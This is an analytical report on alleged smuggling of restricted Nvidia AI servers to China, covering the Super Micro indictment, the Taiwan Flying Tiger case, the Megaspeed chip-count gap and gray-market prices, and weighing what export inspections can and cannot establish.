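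The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. The most specific figure for diversion covers late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. That would be about 1,800 servers at the price in the Earthmade order, or perhaps 1,000 if most held newer, more expensive chips. The $510 million alone is more than the roughly $360 million that may have left the country in all five broker cases combined.

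### Documents, holds and leases

Super Micro's staff had to approve each allocation of servers to Company-1. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives got these approvals with false documents and messages that presented Company-1 as the end user. End-use certificates can be falsified in the same way, but here the compliance team also faced pressure from inside the company, and a customer brought in by a co-founder is much harder to refuse than an unknown broker.

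As Company-1 bought more, compliance staff put holds on its shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed. A hold is one of the strongest tools a seller has, because the seller still has the goods and doesn't need to prove anything. But it works only if the staff who impose it can keep it in place when a senior executive wants the goods shipped.

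The auditors also wanted to know where Company-1 would run so many machines. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 such servers need about 20 megawatts before cooling. That is twice the size at which BIS recommends additional scrutiny of a data centre. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough space.

A lease should be better evidence than a certificate, because it names the data centre's operator, who could confirm whether Company-1 was a tenant and how much power it had reserved. If the auditors accepted the lease without contacting the operator, they were still relying on the buyer's word.

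Outsiders had looked at some of Super Micro's exports before this. After Ernst & Young resigned as the company's auditor in October 2024, a new board member, with a law firm and forensic accountants, reviewed 11 export transactions that the accounting firm had raised. Super Micro said she saw no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls. By then the alleged scheme had been running for about a year. If the indictment is right, either the review did not cover sales to Company-1 or the reviewers found the paperwork convincing.

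### The count in August and the visit in December

In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say that these were non-working copies of Super Micro's products and that the real servers were already in China. The defendants allegedly organised a team in Southeast Asia to set up thousands of these copies, according to Fortune (2026).

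The count may well have been accurate, in that the warehouse probably held 2,107 objects that looked like servers. But it may not have covered everything Company-1 had bought. At $281,000 to $500,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 9,000 servers. Company-1 may have claimed to keep the rest elsewhere, or may have bought some of them later, but an auditor would have had to compare the count with Super Micro's sales records to find out.

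Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage what auditors could see. One auditor was away, staying with a buyer, when he should have been working. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes him as a Super Micro employee who missed a separate inspection. An auditor who accepts a customer's hospitality may still be honest, but he has a reason not to upset the customer.

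The Commerce Department made its own visit, a post-shipment verification, in December 2025. Company-1 again had dummies in a rented warehouse, including some from August. On December 18, before the inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker putting serial-number stickers on the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while pretending to be an assistant at Company-1's law firm.

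It is unclear whether the officer believed him. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) says that the group used the dummies "to fool" the department. Prosecutors say more cautiously that it used them "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. They filed the indictment about three months after the inspection, which is fast compared with most of the broker cases. Investigators may therefore have already suspected Company-1 when the officer arrived. If so, the visit may have been useful mainly for showing how Company-1 would respond.

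### What the checks achieved

The compliance team probably slowed the trade, since a hold delays a shipment even if someone later lifts it, but it did not prevent the $510 million in diversions in the spring of 2025. The August audit came three months after those shipments, and the government's visit seven months after. A perfect inspection on either date would have revealed that the servers were missing and allowed Super Micro to refuse further orders, but nobody could have recovered the missing servers.

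The checks also made the scheme more expensive, but only slightly for its size. If each dummy cost $1,000, which is only a guess, 2,107 of them would have cost about $2.1 million, less than half a percent of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in those three weeks.

The greater burden was probably the risk of getting caught. To deceive an inspector in person, the group needed a warehouse, a crew, fake machines and someone to talk to the officer. Each of these produced witnesses, messages or video, whereas a buyer who only signs a false certificate leaves much less evidence. The March indictment charged Sun with three conspiracies, and he later pleaded guilty to a fourth count, which concerned obstruction of justice and may well relate to the inspection.

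### Where the case stands

AsiaOne reports that Sun entered his plea on October 8, 2026, while EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12. The October date for the plea is secure because AsiaOne and Constantin (2026) both published reports of it on October 10. Constantin's article, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, already described the plea as part of a deal. The November date could be when the agreement appeared in the court record, or it could be a mistake.

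The agreement requires Sun to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court has set his sentencing for September 8, 2027. His plea is good evidence that a conspiracy to send servers to China existed, but it does not establish that Liaw took part. If Sun testifies against him, the jury will have to allow for Sun's interest in a lighter sentence.

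Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Patel (2026) writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. The May date is more likely to be current because it comes from the later report, but it could be for a hearing other than the trial. Prosecutors say that Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

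Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to investors that the men had deceived the company, and in August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who resigned after his arrest. The company's account fits the indictment, in which its compliance team is one of the targets of the deception, but the company also has an obvious interest in presenting itself as a victim. Two of its independent directors are investigating with outside lawyers and forensic accountants.

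### The Taiwan case

Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought a similar case on August 24, 2026. They charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery, and a ninth in a related case about money taken from a distributor, according to Techzine's *Nvidia employee suspected of smuggling Supermicro servers*. The eight include two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, who is not the Chang in the New York case but has the same name. No court has ruled on the charges.

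The servers held B300 chips, newer than any in the New York indictment, and the rules for these sales were strict. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell the servers. For an order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The order in question, for 130 servers, was well above that threshold, but the servers would draw only about 2 megawatts, far below the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny.

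The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers. Prosecutors allege that two of its managers intended to resell the machines from the start and got the company onto the approved list by undisclosed means. The servers were supposedly going into space rented from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre operator. Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers, and the defendants allegedly knew it.

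Nvidia's Chang and one of the Super Micro managers still took "unsuspecting" colleagues to inspect a data centre, and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). Chang then told Nvidia that the verification was complete, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

The Taiwan case involved a real data centre and a lie about what the buyer could do with it, whereas the servers in the Southeast Asia case were allegedly fake. A visitor to a working data centre cannot see whose lease covers which rack or how much electricity is still available. One of the accused was a project manager at the landlord, Chief Telecom, so even a phone call to the company might have produced a false answer if it had reached him.

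Flying Tiger received the servers in stages:

- It took delivery of two, but its original customer could not pay, and the head of a Super Micro distributor allegedly referred it to a buyer in China.
- It obtained another 64 after giving Super Micro a false statement. Of these first 66 servers, 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 went there directly.
- Of a final 64, eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56.

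Of the 130 servers, 74 allegedly reached China and 56, or 43 percent, did not. Staged delivery lets a seller check earlier units with little effort before shipping more. Super Micro could have asked to see the first two machines running at Chief Telecom before releasing the first batch of 64. According to the prosecutors' account, it accepted a statement from the buyer instead.

In June 2026, agents searched 12 places, including the offices of Super Micro, Chief Telecom and the distributor Albatron, and the number of suspects rose from three to nine (Quartz, 2026). At that point, investigators put the number of servers at about 50. At least some of the servers had passed a Taiwanese customs inspection before they left for Japan.

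Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of its two former employees, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). If so, the company's cooperation after the sale did more to stop the trade than its inspection before the sale. Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list, The Next Web reports. That probably cuts off some honest buyers too, and it suggests Nvidia no longer trusted its earlier approvals.

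### What an inspector can establish

An inspector who counts servers learns how many objects were at a site that day. To conclude that nobody has diverted the chips, the inspector also needs to know that the objects are working servers and the same ones the seller delivered.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting machines or boxes | How many objects are there | Whether they work or contain any chips |
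| Reading serial numbers on labels | That the labels match the sales record | Whether the labels belong to these machines |
| Opening a server | That it contains what look like the right parts | Whether they are the parts the seller delivered |
| Switching a server on and reading its chips' serial numbers electronically | That these particular chips are there | Where they will be next month |
| Confirming lease and power supply with the landlord | That the buyer has room for the servers | Whether the servers will go there |

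Checking serial numbers is less rigorous than people think. A list of 2,107 matching numbers seems hard to fake because the maker assigns each number to one machine, but the buyer has received the genuine machines, with their labels and boxes, before sending them on. The matching numbers are reliable evidence only if each label is still on its original machine.

Inspectors would usually learn more by testing a few servers thoroughly than by counting all of them. Suppose one server in ten is fake. An inspector who picks 22 at random and switches them on has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.9²²). If all the servers are fake, as prosecutors allege of those in Company-1's warehouse, testing one is enough. The inspector has to choose the machines, because a buyer who chose them could pass the inspection with only a few genuine ones.

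An ordinary warehouse may lack the power or cooling to run an AI server, so the inspector might have to take a machine away or come back once the buyer has installed it. BIS's few officers abroad also had little time for such checks in 2025.

It is also odd to keep so many AI servers in a warehouse, because a company would normally want them running before newer chips reduce their value. At the price in the Earthmade order, 2,107 servers would cost about $590 million. The delay may be innocent, since data centres often wait months for a grid connection, but an auditor could ask when and where the servers would be installed and check with the operator of that site.

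Advance notice also helps a dishonest buyer. In both alleged warehouse inspections, the group had time to prepare the dummies. A surprise visit would have made that harder, but an official working abroad usually needs the cooperation of the host government and the company. Even the best inspection covers only one day. This is one reason for the interest in location verification, in which the chip helps to show roughly where it is running.

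### Sellers inspecting their own customers

The two indictments accuse five people who worked for Super Micro or Nvidia. All five worked in sales, distribution or the management of a sales office, and none in compliance. In Taiwan, the companies' own rules made sales staff part of the inspection, so they were checking whether sales they wanted to make should go ahead.

A salesperson gets credit for a large order within months, while any penalty for a diverted shipment arrives years later and may fall on the company. Prosecutors say that the New York defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Liaw also controlled $464 million worth of Super Micro shares, according to The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use*, so he stood to gain from a customer buying $2.5 billion worth of servers, whoever ran them. His shareholding does not show that he committed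 a crime, since many honest executives own as much.

Employees can be tempted by illegal payments as well as ordinary pay. In the Keelung case, one Super Micro manager allegedly agreed to share the proceeds of an illegal sale with the other. Prosecutors say the Flying Tiger manager who is still wanted made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 on each. A buyer making that much profit can offer an employee far more than a sales bonus. Moving the inspection from sales to another department would not remove the risk of bribery, but the buyer would have to bribe someone who did not already want the sale to go through.

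Sales staff usually know the customer best, so removing them from the process altogether would lose useful information. They could still supply it while someone else chose the auditor, set the date of the visit and released the goods. After the arrests, Super Micro named a new chief compliance officer, who reports to the general counsel, who reports to Liang. The person who can hold a shipment therefore still answers indirectly to the executive who promises investors higher revenue. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would create a compliance post reporting to both its chief executive and its board, according to EconoTimes. Reporting directly to the board would matter most when a senior executive is pressing for a shipment, as in Liaw's case, though Liaw was also on the board.

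Insiders do not explain every failure. Nobody has accused the Commerce Department's officer of helping Company-1, and convincing dummies could fool an honest inspector who only looks and counts. But insiders seem to have mattered a great deal before the goods left the seller. Tommy Shad English had no known help inside the seller or the chip maker, and his first Thai order failed after the chip maker could not verify the end user. Flying Tiger faced a similar check and allegedly passed because the people responsible for answering it were working with the company. An on-site check before delivery may therefore stop many buyers who can forge a certificate but can't recruit an accomplice at the seller.

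## Counting chips at a large customer: the Megaspeed case

Investigators can compare the number of chips a customer has bought with the number they can find. Bloomberg did this in December 2025 for Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, chips used for AI) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to the passages of Bloomberg's report that Epoch AI quotes.

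The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, worth roughly $1.7 billion. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed, and it denies wrongdoing. The gap is weaker evidence than a forged certificate or an incriminating text message because it can have innocent causes, but it involves far more chips than any of the broker cases. Epoch AI estimates the missing capacity at about 111,000 H100e but allows that none of it may have been diverted.

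### A cloud company with real data centres

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. About five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, who appears to be the executive American officials call Alice Huang. In November 2023 a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, later Megaspeed's chief executive, bought the business. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's findings.

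Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. By November 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of hardware, about 800 times its cash balance at the end of 2023.

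Megaspeed's purchases, like Hao Global's, were far beyond its visible means, but Megaspeed had a business that could explain how it paid for them. It rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and such rentals were generally legal at the time. Cloud companies often borrow against contracts with large customers. *MegaSpeed*, a short review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a "massive buildout across Malaysia" and names Alibaba as the primary customer.

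The reviewers could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud to test it, which would be unsurprising if Alibaba had rented most of the capacity. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that only two employees were present when a reporter visited the company's Singapore office. That is odd for a buyer of this size, but less so if most of the staff work in Malaysia.

Megaspeed is probably not the "Company-1" in the Super Micro indictment, though both are large buyers in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia directly and from Aivres, another server maker.

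### How the two totals were reached

The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Customs declarations usually give a description, quantity and value for each shipment. To count chips, an analyst must work out what each machine contains. A standard AI server holds eight GPUs, while a large Nvidia rack can hold 72, so confusing the two would badly distort the total.

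Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 chips gives about $34,000 per chip, close to the roughly $35,000 in the Earthmade order, so the analysts probably did not misread the machines on a large scale. This rough check would not reveal double counting, because if Megaspeed brought a server into Malaysia and later moved it to Indonesia, both its chips and its value could appear twice. The true total could also be higher, because the records leave out anything sent straight to a site in Thailand or Singapore.

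For the other figure, Nvidia's teams visited data centres and listed the servers and racks that Megaspeed owned. Bloomberg's phrase "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" suggests someone counted the machines and multiplied by the number of chips each should hold. Nobody appears to have alleged that these machines were dummies like those in Company-1's warehouse.

The published figures are not quite consistent. More than half of the imported chips, at least 68,000, were from Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. That would leave more than 60,000 Blackwells missing, which is more than the total gap between the chips imported and the chips catalogued. It would also mean that the teams catalogued around 80,000 older chips, although Megaspeed had imported fewer than 68,000.

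The two counts must therefore cover somewhat different things. "More than half" may refer to value rather than number, or the 86,000 may include racks in storage or machines that another company had imported. The 50,000 is best read as approximate. Whichever explanation is right, most of the missing chips seem to be Blackwells. A smuggler would want those most, but they were also the last to arrive, so an honest company would probably install them last.

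### Where the missing chips could be

| Possible explanation | Why the count would miss the chips | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened boxes | Megaspeed had not installed them | Opening the boxes and reading the chips' serial numbers |
| Transit | They arrived after Nvidia's visits | Delivery papers with dates |
| Sites not visited | Nvidia's teams did not go to every site | Leases and electricity bills for each site |
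| Double counting | One machine crossed two borders | Matching serial numbers in both sets of import papers |
| Lawful resale | Another company in the region owns them | Sales contracts and a visit to the new owner |
| Diversion | They are in China | Serial numbers of chips found there |

Several of these could be true at once. Another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, which may have been too late for Nvidia's count. Bloomberg also found that the data centres Nvidia had described to officials in Washington differed from those in Megaspeed's own public account. That could mean that Nvidia had not seen some sites, or that Megaspeed had exaggerated to impress customers.

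The rules gave Megaspeed a reason to buy more than it could install. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start requiring permits for Southeast Asia. An honest company expecting to need a permit would buy early and store the chips until its buildings were ready, but a company planning to send chips to China would have had the same reason to hurry.

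But 50,000 AI chips worth $1.7 billion would lose about $28 million a month in storage, if they lose their value evenly over five years. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months when Bloomberg published. That would be a long time to store them, but it is possible for a company whose buildings lacked power.

An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of stored chips matched the number missing from the data centres. That comparison could have shown whether the stored chips accounted for most of the gap.

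Bloomberg also found reasons to ask whether chips had gone to China. In a 2024 presentation to investors, written in Mandarin, Megaspeed described a very large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding had advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips. Neither proves diversion, because companies can exaggerate to investors and engineers in Shanghai can work remotely on servers in Malaysia. The presentation also came before most of the Blackwell purchases, so it cannot show where those chips went. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

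Megaspeed told Bloomberg by email that it complied with the laws of all relevant countries, including US export controls, and referred further questions to Nvidia. After Bloomberg published its report, Megaspeed denied any part in illegal deliveries and said the article could cause misunderstandings. It does not seem to have published a list of sites or an inventory, which would have answered the report better than a denial.

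### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia had for some time denied that its sales in the region were a sign of smuggling. When Singapore became its second-largest source of revenue, the company said that customers there handled invoices for goods going elsewhere, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue in fiscal year 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek* quotes the statement. This plausibly explains the billing figures, but it doesn't show where the goods went after their first delivery.

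In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed and would visit again. If the 86,000 figure is right, then for this to be true Nvidia must have found most of the other 50,000 in warehouses or at other sites.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His statement added little to the evidence that smuggling happens, since Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty almost 14 months earlier. But it means that Nvidia, which has the best information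 about its own sales, no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled.

Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating the company and its affiliates. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up, and Huang said that at some point during the inspections Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

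Nvidia did this in June 2025, so it had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about five months when it said in November that the chips were where they should be. Perhaps later visits had settled Nvidia's doubts, and it kept the company on the list because of the government's investigation. But readers could not have learned from the November statement that Megaspeed had resisted an inspection.

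Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang over earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he replied, "It was not a lie," and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He may well have believed this, but inspectors who cannot open every box are less likely to find evidence, so "no evidence" means little unless Nvidia also says how many boxes they opened.

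Senators also raised a conflict of interest. Huang had been in a personal relationship with Alice Huang while her company was buying billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, and he conceded that he had not told the board or the government. AP describes Teter's testimony from the day before as contradictory. Huang's account of the boxes is still fairly credible, because it makes Nvidia's earlier assurances look worse.

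Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed came too late to affect most of Megaspeed's purchases. NPR reports that Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Megaspeed then made most of those purchases in April and May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June, a month after federal investigators asked for its sales records. That request may have influenced the decision as much as the boxes did.

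The batch of Blackwells that arrived in November 2025 is harder to explain, since Nvidia had supposedly stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. A server maker may have been filling an older order, or Megaspeed may have moved machines it already owned between countries. Nvidia's list was internal, so another seller might not have known about it or had any legal duty to follow it.

### The investigations

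The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the American investigation in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

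That check took place in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Most of Megaspeed's operations were in Malaysia, and the 136,000 chips had entered Malaysia and Indonesia. Agents in Singapore could question executives and perhaps collect records, but they could not have counted many of the chips. Singapore has no authority over a warehouse in Malaysia, so counting the chips there would have required another government's help.

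The New York Times reported a less orderly transfer to the Justice Department, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2025, Teter emailed the agents working on the case to say that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

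The departments said their joint statement was partly meant to correct inaccurate reporting, but it does not mention the emails. The two accounts could both be true, since the Justice Department may have taken over because the case had become criminal and also have been worried about the contact. Either way, BIS depended on Nvidia for sales records while Nvidia had an interest in how the investigation ended.

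On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). By default, BIS will refuse any application to supply them, whatever the goods. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

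The listing came about 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, and its scope is disputed. Pereira reports in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain US technology. This could matter because Nvidia's contractors make its chips in Taiwan. BIS rejects his reading and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

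Singapore's police are investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to Cryptorank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. They had earlier detained Huang Le for questioning and restricted her travel, but she was out of custody by December 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the investigation was continuing. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had seen no clear evidence of violations. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

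American investigators have also been examining whether Megaspeed is really a Chinese company. Nvidia has said that it has no Chinese shareholders. If Megaspeed is Chinese, sales of restricted chips to it have needed a licence since late 2023, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. A full count of the chips could therefore clear the company of diversion without settling whether its purchases were legal.

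### Screening a buyer that really exists

Most checks on buyers test whether a company exists and could plausibly use the goods. A visitor to Hao Global would have found an empty office, and the chip maker in the Thai case could not verify that its end user was real. Megaspeed would have passed such checks because it had an office, Nvidia's approval as a partner, working data centres and a famous customer. It would have passed whether it installed all 136,000 chips or sent 50,000 of them to China.

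A real cloud company can divert chips by ordering more than it needs, without having to invent a business as a front company does. Suppose a company running 80,000 chips orders another 8,000. A 10% expansion is unremarkable in a growing industry, and the company could show an inspector a real building with real customers. If it diverted half the chips from such orders, each order would still look reasonable. To detect the diversion, the seller would have to add up all the chips it had delivered and compare the total with the number running.

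Electricity bills could help with that. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and 86,000 would need about 108. That 62-megawatt difference should be easy to see in a bill and is harder to hide than a few missing boxes. But a low bill would show only that chips were not running, so the seller would still have to open the boxes to find out whether the chips were there.

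An established company has more to lose than a front company. Hao Global's owner could have walked away from an empty office, but Megaspeed has data centres to maintain and customers to keep, and BIS can cut it off from replacement parts as well as new chips by adding it to the Entity List. That threat should deter such a company if the government acts quickly, but in this case most of the chips had arrived more than a year before BIS acted.

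Nvidia could have been stricter with a customer this large, for example by refusing to ship more chips until inspectors had found 90 percent of those already delivered, whether running or in boxes. An honest company whose building was delayed could meet that condition by opening its warehouse to inspectors. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those checks would help establish whether Megaspeed is Chinese, but someone would still have to count its chips.

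## Sellers and prices on the Chinese gray market

Reporters have also asked traders in China what smuggled chips they could supply. Reselling restricted chips is not a crime there, so traders can advertise and take calls from strangers. Their answers are useful evidence of prices and delivery times, but traders have a reason to exaggerate how many chips they can get.

### Dozens of sellers in 2024

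In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and contacted 25 of them, according to Epoch AI. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers worth around $300,000, according to a summary by the news site Semafor. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and interviewed 11. Many sellers probably appear in both counts.

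In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, Swanson and Fu describe a Times visit to a huge electronics market in Shenzhen. One vendor there promised delivery in two weeks, and another said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A third businessman said he had recently shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the $103 million delivery.

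The only evidence for the first two claims is what the vendors said. The third is stronger, because few people would fake a message about a $103 million delivery to impress a journalist, but it still doesn't show who received the servers or whether they worked. Swanson and Fu write that the scale of the trade was unclear.

The Information, a technology news site, described a slightly larger order that year. An electrical appliance company in eastern China wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, for $120 million, and went to a broker in Malaysia, who arranged for it to set up a shell company there. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre, and the chips left for China some weeks after they arrived.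 An inspector who visited in those weeks would have seen the real servers in the data centre.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites for restricted chips in late 2024 and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400 chips, which matches Grunewald and Fist's figure of around 100,000 in stock.

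That total is much less reliable than the count of listings. It depends on the assumptions that sellers who gave no figure had as much stock as those who did, and that no two sellers were offering the same chips. Brokers often advertise goods they have yet to buy. If ten brokers each advertised the same 1,200 chips from one supplier, those chips would add 12,000 to the total. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and say that some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. That is also the safest way to read the newspapers' seller counts, although researchers have since used those counts in statistical models of the whole trade.

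### From six chips to several thousand

In the smallest shipment in these investigations, a Chinese student carried six chips through Singapore customs for a fee of $600, or $100 a chip, when each chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI's list of cases also includes a Shenzhen merchant with 60 older A100s. The largest brokered deal on the list, by a trader identified only as Mike, is for 4,800 chips.

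Small sales can come from large smuggling operations, since a broker who brings in 2,000 chips can sell them eight at a time. A customer who wants one server never has to deal with Nvidia, Dell or an American distributor, because someone else has already signed the end-use certificate and got through whatever checks the original seller made. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor told the Washington Post in November 2026 that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. If he was telling the truth, buyers from other countries under US restrictions could use the same shops.

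Chinese universities and research institutes also buy restricted chips in small lots. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit, found that they obtained at least 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each.

According to Semafor's summary, the quantities on offer in mid-2024 were too small for a technology giant but could be enough for a start-up or a small research institute. The orders for 2,000 to 4,800 chips were larger than that suggests, but a company that needed tens of thousands of chips for a large data centre would still have to place many of them. Each order would involve more brokers and shipments, which might attract attention.

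### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in about three months. The B200, then one of Nvidia's newest chips, was widely available, and a rack of eight cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $490,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. At those prices, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 to 2,400 racks. One company, Gate of the Era, had sales of almost $400 million, equivalent to roughly 800 to 950 racks.

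The Financial Times drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. This is better evidence than a count of advertisements. One distributor compared the choice of vendors to a seafood market. Many outlets repeated the $1 billion figure, but all relied on the same investigation. Singh (2025) noted in *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* that Reuters could not verify it independently.

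A month earlier, people in the industry had told the Wall Street Journal that smuggling had become harder, partly because of American pressure, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge US Chip Curbs Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives*. Some Chinese developers were instead taking their data abroad to use chips there. Both reports could be right if the Journal's sources needed large clusters and the Financial Times was describing traders who sold a few racks at a time. The distributor may also have been talking up his own market.

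The $1 billion also probably overlaps with the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment, which allegedly went to China that spring. The Financial Times saw Super Micro's logo on some of the goods it investigated, and Epoch AI says it cannot tell how many servers are in both figures. Adding the two could therefore count a server once when it left Taiwan and again when someone sold it in China.

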